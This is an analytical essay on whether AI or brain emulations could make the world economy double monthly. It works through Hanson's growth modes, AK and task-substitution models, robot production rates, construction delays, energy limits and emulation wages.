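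The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. He envisaged tiny machines that would position individual molecules to build a very wide range of structures, including copies of themselves. Forethought makes this technology the final stage of its sequence because small things are quicker to build. A small machine has more surface per gram than a large one, so it can take in material faster.

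Instead of building replicating machines from scratch, engineers might modify or imitate living things, which already multiply quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought suggests replicators with instincts that make them stop multiplying under certain conditions and start building increasingly complex machines. Alternatively, an AI could direct what they build.

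A new growth mode would need replicators that could make not only copies of themselves but also computer chips, ships and hospitals, or the machines that make them. Forethought thinks that bacteria, and perhaps fruit flies, may be too simple for this. Companies have used engineered microbes to make insulin since the 1980s, but they do so in factories that people design, build and run. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler.

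Hanson's figure of under 10% of GDP applies to nanotechnology in an economy where people still design, direct and sell everything. If AI did that work, nanotechnology could affect far more of the economy. But in that case machines would already have replaced most human labour, and nanotechnology would speed up a growth mode that AI had started.

### Whether a new mode needs an intelligence explosion

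In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design an even better one, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. Hanson argues that unless "intelligence" just means being mentally good at everything, this is only one of thousands of possible feedback loops, and that people need strong additional reasons to single it out. He doesn't claim that such an explosion is impossible.

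He also thinks a new mode could begin without one. By his estimate, factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but people take many years to raise and educate. Extra machines are of little use without extra workers, so the economy now grows mainly through innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the supply of machines and workers could grow together, and in an AK model the economy might double every month or so. The substitutes would need to be about as capable as people, but they wouldn't need to become any smarter.

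Hanson also argues that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as people, those machines would already be able to do people's jobs. Factories would therefore be producing labour before any intelligence explosion, which would start in an economy already growing much faster.

Forethought disputes this order. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the whole economy, takes place on computers and leaves plenty of written records to learn from. An AI could therefore become good enough to do AI research before robots could do most manual work. Its developer could run millions of copies as soon as training finished, but making millions of robots would take years. Forethought also estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. In this account, automated research comes first,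 and the AI systems it produces then direct the workers and design the robots.

Anton Korinek, an economist who now leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could trigger a large growth explosion within three years, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026).

Hanson's order could also be reversed if AI improves faster than businesses adopt it. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four years and 75% that it takes less than ten. It forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Human-level machines would then still come first, as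 Hanson predicted, but they would not transform growth before smarter machines existed.

AI companies reported large changes in their own research during 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its AI system Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the OpenAI system's successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended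 AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research advances, and none demonstrates a sustained doubling of the pace. A more direct indicator is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but that change began when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026. If the pace had doubled again, the later figure would be closer to 30 (author's calculations).

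Diminishing returns could explain why more automation hasn't produced a clearer acceleration. Hanson has argued that progress in a field rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. If so, doubling the pace takes four times as much research effort, so AI would have to free three-quarters of researchers' time. If it freed 26%, total effort would rise by about 35% and the pace by about 16% (author's calculations). But AI could contribute much more than the time it frees, because a company can run as many copies as it has computers for.

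Faster AI research might also take a long time to affect output. Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags" before advances in AI change economic growth.

### Which technology would come first

Hanson favoured emulation in 2008 because it didn't require anyone to understand the mind. He expected adequate scanners and computers within a few decades if trends continued, and he thought copying a brain offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century.

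Around the time of *The Age of Em* in 2016, he supported this by estimating that, at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and longer in most. The latest demonstrations did not change his mind because he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive. If ordinary AI was 300 years away and emulations arrived halfway through, the economy would still have to double about ten times before ordinary AI caught up. An emulation economy that doubled every month could do that in ten months. Emulations would run faster than human brains, so those months would feel to them like at least ten centuries.

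Hanson's confidence in emulation later weakened. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put human-level AI at least a century away and expected progress in many small steps, with plenty of warning. When the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he guessed that emulation was only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. In a 2023 post, to which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies, he wrote that the next transition would likely come from a shift to an economy dominated by AI, possibly but not necessarily in the form of emulations.

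Hanson's estimate from past rates of progress now looks badly wrong. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, writes that a sensible futurist would once have bet against seeing either technology in their lifetime. A quarter of a century later, machine learning, not brain measurement, has produced digital intelligence. Neither technology yet meets Hanson's standard of doing nearly all human work. But human emulation is probably decades away, so it would come first only if machine learning stalled for a long time.

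AI could also make brain emulation arrive sooner, as PATHFINDER has already sped up brain mapping. But emulations would then arrive in an economy where AI already did much of the work. They might never compete with software designed for a particular job, in which case they would matter little for growth.

Hanson has not presented any of this as a major change of mind. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he writes that recent events have taught us little about the social effects of AI. He also refers to "AIs (and ems)" and expects that the populations of both could grow very fast. He gave a talk on *The Age of Em* in Puerto Rico the same year.

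The order of arrival has little effect on Hanson's basic argument for faster growth, which requires only that factories can quickly make machines able to do almost all human work. It has more effect on how sudden the change would be. In IEEE Spectrum, he compared human tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The sea normally covers a few tasks at a time, which often raises the value of the tasks still above water. But if it reached a wide plateau, a small further rise would cover a huge number of jobs at once.

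He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were emulations, because an emulation would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. AI built by machine learning, by contrast, can be excellent at one task but poor at another that people find easy. It is therefore more likely to take over jobs gradually, and growth would speed up less abruptly than if emulations came first (author's inference).

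## How fast an economy could double once its workers are manufactured

Hanson's argument that factories could one day make workers as well as machines also leads to a doubling time of about a month, without using data on foragers or farmers. Growth theory supports the general direction of this argument, but whether the economy would double in a month or in a year or two depends on what machine workers cost, how fast factories can produce more factories, and how much work still requires people.

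### Why extra machines lose their value today

Economists often describe production with the formula

Y = A × K^β × L^(1−β)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent β is capital's share of income, about a third in rich countries. If the workforce stays the same, doubling capital raises output by only 26%. Doubling output takes eight times as much capital, so each machine then produces a quarter as much as before (author's calculations). Machines also wear out, and eventually the economy spends all its savings on replacing them. After that, output grows only if the workforce grows or technology improves.

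Now suppose that factories can build workers, in the form of robots or of computers that run AI or emulations. Owners would divide their spending so that the last dollar earned as much in workers as in machines, which would keep the ratio of workers to machines fixed. Twice the spending would buy twice as many of both and produce twice the output. Output is then proportional to all capital, including the workers:

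Y = A × K

In this AK model, A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy saves a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, then

growth rate = s × A − δ

For example, suppose a robot and its equipment cost $200,000 and add $100,000 of value a year, so A, the annual output per dollar of capital, is 0.5. If the economy saves 40% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.15, or 15% a year, and the economy doubles every 4.6 years. Unlike today's economy, it can sustain this growth without better technology or more people.

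Doubling every month requires a continuously compounded growth rate of about 830% a year. With the same saving rate, the robot and its equipment would have to produce their own value every two and a half weeks, or every six weeks even if nobody consumed anything (author's calculations). The AK model therefore explains how fast, steady growth could continue, but the rate depends entirely on the numbers put into it.

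### What machine workers would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate those numbers for an economy like that of the United States, with $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers. Their question is when growth would exceed 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. If technology stays constant and a machine that does an average worker's job costs c, the condition is

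c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They base c on a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Hardware of that speed cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% would be just enough for growth of 30% a year. If the brain instead performs 10^16 operations a second, a higher estimate, the hardware would cost ten times as much and explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices.

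In this model, growth is proportional to the saving rate and to c^(−0.7), so we can also calculate what a monthly doubling would require. The table ignores wear, which has little effect when growth is fast (author's calculations).

| Cost of a machine worker | Share of output saved | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 20% | 12 years |
| $15,000 | 20% | 2.3 years |
| $15,000 | 50% | 11 months |
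| $1,500 | 50% | 2.2 months |
| $480 | 50% | 1 month |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years. At that pace, a $15,000 worker would cost $480 after about 12 years (author's calculation). But their estimate covers only computing. Industrial robot systems cost around $100,000 each. At a 20% saving rate, adding one to every $15,000 worker would lengthen the doubling time from 2.3 years to nearly ten, unless each robot did the work of several people (author's calculation). Robots may become cheaper as factories make more of them, though probably not as quickly as computers do.

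The estimate also assumes that computers can match the brain's efficiency and that buying them in vast numbers doesn't raise their price. By the same estimate of brain speed, all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

### Hanson's machine-intelligence model

In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, fast growth comes mainly from the falling price of computers. The model isn't an AK model, because Hanson assumes diminishing returns even when labour and every kind of capital increase together.

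His production formula has three inputs besides technology: labour, with an exponent α of 0.25; ordinary computers, with an exponent γ of 0.02; and all other capital, with an exponent β of 0.5. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost more than people, nobody builds them, and steady growth is

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, which Hanson sets at 1% a year, and h is the population growth rate, at 1.5%. The rate at which computer prices fall is p. If prices halve every two years, p is about 35%, and world product grows by 4.3% a year.

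Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to build, investors buy them whenever labour is scarce. Steady growth becomes

(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Cheaper computers now lower the cost of all labour, so the weight on p rises from 0.02 to 0.27. The denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.23 because investment can also increase labour. Growth rises to 45% a year, and world product doubles every 18 months.

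| Change to the main case | Doubling time with machine workers |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| All three exponents are 20% larger | under 6 months |
| People keep some jobs, with an exponent of 0.05 | 27 months |
| Computer prices halve every 2.5 years | 23 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 16 years |
| The three exponents add up to 0.985 instead of 0.77 | 1 month |

The last three rows are the author's calculations. In the rows with larger exponents, general technology grows more slowly, to keep economic growth before machine workers about the same. If computer prices stopped falling, as in the fifth row, growth would surge for a while as machines replaced people, then return to about 4.3% a year, the rate before they arrived. The sixth row shows that the model can produce Hanson's monthly doubling, but only very close to constant returns, where a small change in the exponents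 changes the result enormously.

In another variant, technology improves with experience, so faster growth also speeds up technological progress. Cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady growth rate exists because growth keeps accelerating. The result is so sensitive to the exponent that this variant can't support any particular doubling time. Hanson set it aside to keep his estimates conservative.

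Some of his other assumptions make growth faster than it would be in practice. Capital never wears out, and new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them. In the model, an economy growing by 45% a year also has to invest about three-quarters of its output if investors demand a return two percentage points above the growth rate (author's calculation). People might save that much if returns were high enough, as in the fast mode of Hanson's 1998 essay on investment capital.

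Hanson also extends the model to an economy where machines take over jobs gradually, beginning with those in which people have the smallest advantage. The transition could still be fast. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in a job that is harder to automate than 75% of jobs as in one that is harder than only 25%. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

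He thought the results might seem too far from experience to take seriously, so he pointed to his historical projection. Its median forecast at the time was that the economy would be doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without such a change.

### How fast factories and robots multiply

Hanson's monthly doubling rests on his estimate that factories double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* doesn't show how he arrived at this range.

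Forethought checked the doubling speed against US manufacturing data. In 2022, manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). If all that value had been new capital, they would have taken about two years at that rate to match their existing stock. To double their capital every month, they would need to add about 17 times as much value per dollar of capital, even if they reinvested all of it (author's calculation).

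Hanson's range may reflect sales instead of value added. A car plant can sell goods worth as much as its equipment within weeks or months, but most of the price pays for steel, parts and electricity from other companies, which need capital too. An economy that has to reproduce everything therefore grows more slowly than one would estimate from the sales of its final assembly plants (author's inference).

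Forethought adjusts the two-year figure in both directions. Factory labor makes up very roughly half the cost of production, and an automated economy would have to build robots to do that work, which lengthens the doubling time. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI management might make them two to four times as productive. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year or less.

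Its other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the usual productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of about $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would require building new factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years. The $100,000 price also depends on the manufacturer spreading the cost of its plant over many years. If the plant had to pay for itself within one year instead of ten, that part of the robot's cost would be ten times higher. Allowing for these problems lengthens the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and including free mental labour from AI shortens it to about one.

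Forethought acknowledges that the payback calculation is the weaker of the two. The calculation values the robots' work at today's wages, but millions of robots offering the same labour would push those wages down (author's inference). Forethought also gives inconsistent estimates of how long the first doubling would take, with "on the order of a year" in its summary and "a few years" at the end of its appendix.

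Actual production is slower. Denain and Rivière find that yearly robot output doubles about every three years on average, though their figures for different types range from six months to eight years. They also examined how production of other goods responded to sudden rises in demand. In the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and that of synthetic rubber from no growth to 4.65-fold. Rubber output was therefore doubling every five to six months (author's calculation). But wartime governments took workers, materials and whole factories from other uses, and an entire economy can't grow that way.

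If robots became useful enough to cause a similar surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million is about 6% of the American labour force (author's calculation). They assume that human workers and managers run the factories, and they leave out robots that help to build more robots, so their estimate applies to the years before an AK economy could begin.

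| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's factories | physical capital | weeks to months |
| Forethought, first doubling | robots and other machines | about 1 year |
| Hanson's machine-intelligence model | world product | 18 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, $15,000 worker and 20% saving | output | 2.3 years |
| Denain and Rivière, current trend | yearly robot output | about 3 years |
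| Forethought, eventual limit | robots and other machines | days or weeks |

Forethought gets the doubling time down from a year to days or weeks by assuming that robots become cheaper as more are built. Across the American economy, costs have halved about once for every three doublings of production. If machines that make machines follow the same pattern, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The doubling time falls below a month after 12 doublings, or about five and a half years. If halving the cost takes five doublings instead of three, reaching that speed takes 20 doublings and more than nine years (author's calculations).

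Fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so complex things can multiply this fast. That doesn't show a factory system could, because rats eat ready-made organic food and don't have to produce chips or smelt steel. Starting with fewer than 100,000 humanoids, Forethought also extended the cost trend until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The doubling time fell to between a few days and less than a second. The lower figure is absurd, so the trend must break down before reaching it.

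The starting point also matters, because robots depend on mines, power stations and chip plants, which already exist on a vast scale and have much less room to grow than robots do. If industry as a whole can expand only a thousandfold, and costs halve every three doublings, a first doubling time of one year shrinks to about five weeks. If costs halve every five doublings, it shrinks only to three months (author's calculations).

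### Work that still needs people

The AK model assumes that machines can do all the necessary work, but Jones's weak links would remain wherever people still had to do an essential task. For example, computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

How much such work slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, here called σ. Below 1, plenty of one task can't make up for too little of another. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share x of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that output is then multiplied by

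(1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They prefer a σ of 0.3 and take mental work to be a third of the economy. At those values, infinitely productive automation of all mental work would raise output by only 18%. With a σ of 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and with 0.75 output would more than triple.

This calculation holds everything else fixed, so people whose tasks are automated don't move to the remaining ones. If all the workers and machines freed by automation did move, output would rise by about 78% instead of 18% (author's calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu include this movement, which explains much of their optimism. With 5% of tasks left to people and a σ of one third, their formula gives an 89-fold rise in output, while the formula above gives a 4.5-fold rise (author's calculation). In practice, the gain would depend on how easily people could switch to the remaining tasks, such as from accounting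 to electrical work or nursing.

Even an 89-fold rise is only about six and a half doublings. Spread over ten years, it would mean average growth of more than 50% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth. At one doubling a month, it would take less than seven months (author's calculations). After that, output could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year. Partial automation could therefore produce a burst of very fast growth, but a lasting growth mode needs machines that can do every essential task.

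People might also insist on human therapists, teachers or athletes even if machines could do those jobs. Others might keep people in charge of important decisions because they didn't trust AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would want humans for perhaps 5 to 10% of tasks, and that neither problem is likely to prevent explosive growth. In their pessimistic case, they assume 25% of tasks and a σ of one third, which still gives an eightfold rise, though that is only three doublings.

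The two papers also disagree about the evidence for σ. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between capital and labour isn't the same as the elasticity between tasks. If Jones and Tonetti are right, we can't tell from these estimates alone how severe the bottlenecks are.

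Their own forecasts, in a preliminary version dated 29 March 2026, depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines improve relative to workers as they have in American business as a whole, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the historical rate, and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

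The historical measurement behind these cases is fragile because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated. They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports 13% growth by 2040 for the fast case, which suggests that the numbers have since changed. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Growth in such a model can also stay slow for a long time before it takes off, because when tasks depend on one another, automating the last few removes the remaining bottlenecks and adds much more output than automating the first few. A long period of modest growth is therefore weak evidence against later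 explosive growth, though it is also what we would see if the last tasks were never automated.

### Returns to scale

Another objection is that growth in an AK model stays steady only if returns are exactly constant, and no known law requires them to be. If output is proportional to K^d instead of K, growth slows when d is below 1, because each unit of capital produces less as the economy expands, and accelerates when d is above 1.

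A small departure matters little in a short mode, though. If d is 0.9, output per unit of capital falls by half after the economy has grown a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. If d is 0.77, the sum of the exponents in Hanson's machine-intelligence model, it falls by about 80% (author's calculations). The growth rate would change noticeably over ten or so doublings, but it could stay far above today's.

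Fixed quantities of land and energy lower d. Research counteracts this, since a larger economy can pay for more of it and everyone can use the same idea at once. Erdil and Besiroglu combine both effects, using a published estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, and conclude that growth would accelerate as long as d is above about 0.68. They think d is probably well above that, although nobody has measured it in an economy with machine workers.

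Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion. In the models they reviewed, fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

More recent work gives research a larger role. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation of tasks advances fast enough.

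That condition is the main point of dispute with Jones and Tonetti, whose fastest case takes until almost 2060. Infinite growth is impossible in either case, so the simulations can show that growth would accelerate but not where it would stop. They also fit poorly with Hanson's forecast of a new steady mode. If research keeps improving the machines, the economy would reach a doubling time of one month and then keep accelerating until it ran into some limit.

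### Construction time and regulation

Construction time causes more trouble for a doubling time of a month than for one of several years. Suppose new capital starts work T years after the economy pays for it. In an economy growing at a rate g, output was smaller by a factor of e^(gT) when buyers ordered the capital that arrives today. Ignoring wear, the growth rate then satisfies

g × e^(gT) = s × A

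Without delay, growth would be s × A. The table shows how delays affect a fast economy and a slower one (author's calculations).

| Delay | Economy that would otherwise double monthly | Economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 2.3 years |
| 6 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 years |
| 1 year | 5.1 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 8 months | 3.5 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model, whose growth threshold is 30% a year. Their conclusion doesn't apply to the monthly doubling Hanson describes. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest built, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Monthly doubling would therefore require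 factories that take days or weeks to build, or much smaller machines that copy themselves (author's inference). Otherwise, making up for a one-year delay would take about 4,000 times as much output per unit of capital (author's calculation).

Permits and safety checks also add to the delay. A year of paperwork would make little difference at 30% growth, but it would rule out a one-month doubling time wherever the rules applied, unless builders could prepare far in advance. Governments could also forbid machines from doing some jobs, which would leave bottlenecks even if machines could do them.

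Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless consider it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They expect it to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. Rivals would be under pressure to use a technology that could bring such wealth and military strength. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament had repealed the restrictions by the 1840s. But the new industries still took decades to spread abroad, so the example doesn't show that a technology can spread in months despite a ban.

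After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth, meaning 30% a year, about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all work. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 28 times faster (author's calculation), and several of their replies to the objections, including the one about construction delays, hold only at the slower rate.

### How long monthly doubling could last

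An economy that doubled every month for two years would grow about 17-million-fold. If it used as much energy and material per unit of output as today's economy does, it would run out of both long before the two years ended.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, though other figures in the same paper imply about 10,000-fold. If the economy and its energy use doubled every month, they would reach the lower limit after 10 months and the higher one after 13. Making ten times as much with each unit of energy would delay either limit by only a little over three months (author's calculations).

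Nuclear fusion could supply more energy than sunlight does, but using that energy would heat the planet. People now use roughly 20 trillion watts. If they used a thousand times as much, all from nuclear power, the waste heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by around 10°C, even without counting effects such as melting ice (author's calculation). Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

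Land and materials also limit growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If these areas grew in step with output, they would fill the rest after six doublings, though taller buildings would reduce the land needed. People extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of material a year. Extracting seventeen million times as much would remove around 6% of the Earth's crust every year (author's calculations). Forethought expects energy rather than raw materials to limit the number of robots, which seems right if machines can recycle most of what they use.

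An economy of software workers could go further, because computers might become vastly more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physical limits allow enough computing on Earth for 10^17 simulated workers, about ten million times today's human population. Starting from as many workers as there are people now, monthly doubling would reach that number in just under two years (author's calculation). Expanding into space wouldn't sustain that pace for much longer. The Sun's total energy output is about 20 trillion times human energy use, which allows only 44 doublings, and the machines would need months or years to travel to where they could collect it (author's calculation).

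Hanson expects the next mode to end after roughly a year because past modes each lasted for a limited number of doublings. The energy figures lead to a similar answer without relying on that pattern, since they allow 10 to 13 doublings at today's efficiency. At the 18-month doubling time in his machine-intelligence model, those doublings would take 15 to 20 years (author's calculation).

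## Total output and income per person in an AI or emulation economy

Hanson's growth modes describe total output, which can rise because there are more people or because income per person is higher. A doubling time doesn't show which of these is happening. Under foraging and farming, almost all growth supported a larger population. Industry is the first mode in which income per person has kept rising. Hanson expects an emulation economy to return to the older pattern, with almost all growth supporting a larger population of emulations.

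### Population and income in past modes

Output is population multiplied by income per person, so the number of times output doubled is the sum of the doublings in population and in income per person. The table uses this to split each period's growth between the two. The farming row combines Kremer's population figures with DeLong's preferred income series, and the last two rows use Maddison's figures from *The World Economy*. The shares are the author's calculations.

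| Period | Population | Income per person | Population's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2,000,000 to 10,000 BC | 400-fold | constant | 100% |
| Farming, 10,000 BC to AD 1500 | 106-fold | 1.5-fold | 92% |
| AD 1000 to 1820 | 4-fold | 1.5-fold | 77% |
| 1820 to 1998 | over 5-fold | over 8-fold | about 44% |

The foraging row is an assumption, because Hanson bases his series on the number of foragers and assumes their income per person was constant. There is more evidence for the farming era. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, calls growth before 1820 "largely extensive", meaning it mostly supported more people. Between AD 1 and 1000, his population figures grow by a sixth and Kremer's by more than half (author's calculation), so the amount of growth is less certain than its split between population and income per person.

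Output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year, which took the American figure from about $3,000 in 1870 to over $50,000 in 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. World product grew faster than that after 1950, partly because world population rose from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 6 billion in 2000, which accounts for more than a third of the growth in Hanson's data. If population stopped growing and income per person rose by 2% a year everywhere, world product would double only every 35 years. With a constant population, the 6.3-year doubling time in the CES version would require income per person to grow nearly six times as fast as it has in the United States (author's calculations).

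### Wages and numbers of emulations

In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson explains growth in each era by what was hard to increase. Foragers could easily have more children but struggled to find new sources of food. Farmers could add people and most kinds of capital, but good land was scarce. In an industrial economy, skilled workers are scarce, which helps explain why wages have risen (author's inference). Copying emulations would end that shortage.

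Hanson told Gizmodo in an interview that an emulation's wage has to cover three things: the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Copying makes each emulation's share of the training cost tiny. If training costs $1 million and the owner makes a million copies, each copy has to earn back only $1.

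In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once emulations of 1,000 different people were competing for jobs, and developers had found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He accepts that minimum wage laws could keep pay higher, and that strong global limits on copying could prevent the fall. But limits on copying would need intensive surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

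Hanson's model of machine intelligence gives a formula for the wage. Investors build machine workers until the last one only just repays its cost, which implies

yearly wage = P × (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall)

Here P is the price of the computer. The wage has to cover the fall in prices because the owner's computer loses value as new ones get cheaper. For a $10,000 computer, with an interest rate of 47% (two percentage points above the model's growth rate) and prices that fall by 35% a year, the wage is $8,200. Two years later, the same computer costs $5,000 and the wage is $4,100 (author's calculations), and a person who did the same work would earn no more than that.

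In this model, output grows by 45% a year while wages fall as fast as computer prices, so the number of machine workers has to grow by about 80% a year. Output rises a thousandfold in about 15 years. Over that time, the number of machine workers rises about 200,000-fold, and income per machine worker falls to about 1/200 of its starting level (author's calculations). *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts the same pattern for emulations, whose wages fall along with computing costs while their numbers grow faster than the economy.

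### A thousandfold rise in output

If the economy doubled every month, output would rise a thousandfold in ten months, leaving less time for computer prices to fall. Suppose that the cost of running an emulation halves over those ten months. At the start there are 8 billion humans, 80 billion emulations running at human speed, and yearly output of $100 trillion. Emulations receive 60% of output as wages, or $750 each a year, and owners of capital receive the rest.

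After ten doublings, yearly output is about $100,000 trillion. If wages still make up 60% of it and each emulation earns half as much as before, or $375 a year, there are 160 trillion emulations, 2,000 times as many as at the start. If costs only halved every two years, as in Hanson's older model, the number of emulations would rise about 1,300-fold and the wage would fall by a quarter (author's calculations).

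A falling wage doesn't necessarily make an emulation worse off. Its main expenses are hardware and energy, and in the example their price has halved too, so $375 buys as much running time as $750 did. Hanson adds that emulations could be poor in this sense without suffering hunger, sickness or physical pain.

Hanson also reminds readers that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes this passage on Econlib (2016), thinks that Hanson's attempts to calm readers consistently backfire. Caplan accepts the economics, though. He calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans in recent centuries, but writes in another Econlib post that it would finally apply once people could copy minds like software.

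The number of emulations also depends on how fast they run. *Variations* estimates that most would run at about 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four, and the cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed. In the example, 80 million fast emulations could replace the 80 billion slow ones. Each would then earn $750,000 per calendar year, or $750 for each of the thousand years it would experience in that time (author's calculations).

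The table shows output per head in the same economy under three ways of counting (author's calculations).

| Who counts | At the start | After ten doublings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | $12,500 | $12.5 million | 1,000-fold rise |
| Humans and emulations, weighted by speed | $1,140 | $625 | 45% fall |
| Humans and fast emulations, each mind once | $12,400 | $595,000 | 48-fold rise |

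### Machine workers as capital

Economists who write about AI mostly count only humans in the population. Davidson, for example, treats advanced AI as capital that can replace labour. Growiec and Prettner (2026) do the same in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and expect output growth to rise towards the historical growth rate of computing power, 20 to 30% a year. If the human population stayed constant, all of that growth would raise income per person.

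The division of income between labour and capital depends on the same choice. In *The Age of Em*, wages' share of world income rises because emulations do almost all the work and Hanson counts what they earn as wages. If the law treated them as property, their earnings would belong to their owners, and labour's share would fall close to zero in the same economy (author's inference). In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says machine minds could be slaves, illegal workers, free tenants whom landlords could evict for unpaid rent, or free debtors whose creditors could repossess them. He thinks his economic conclusions depend little on which is most common. That seems right for total output, but official statistics on wages and profits would differ enormously.

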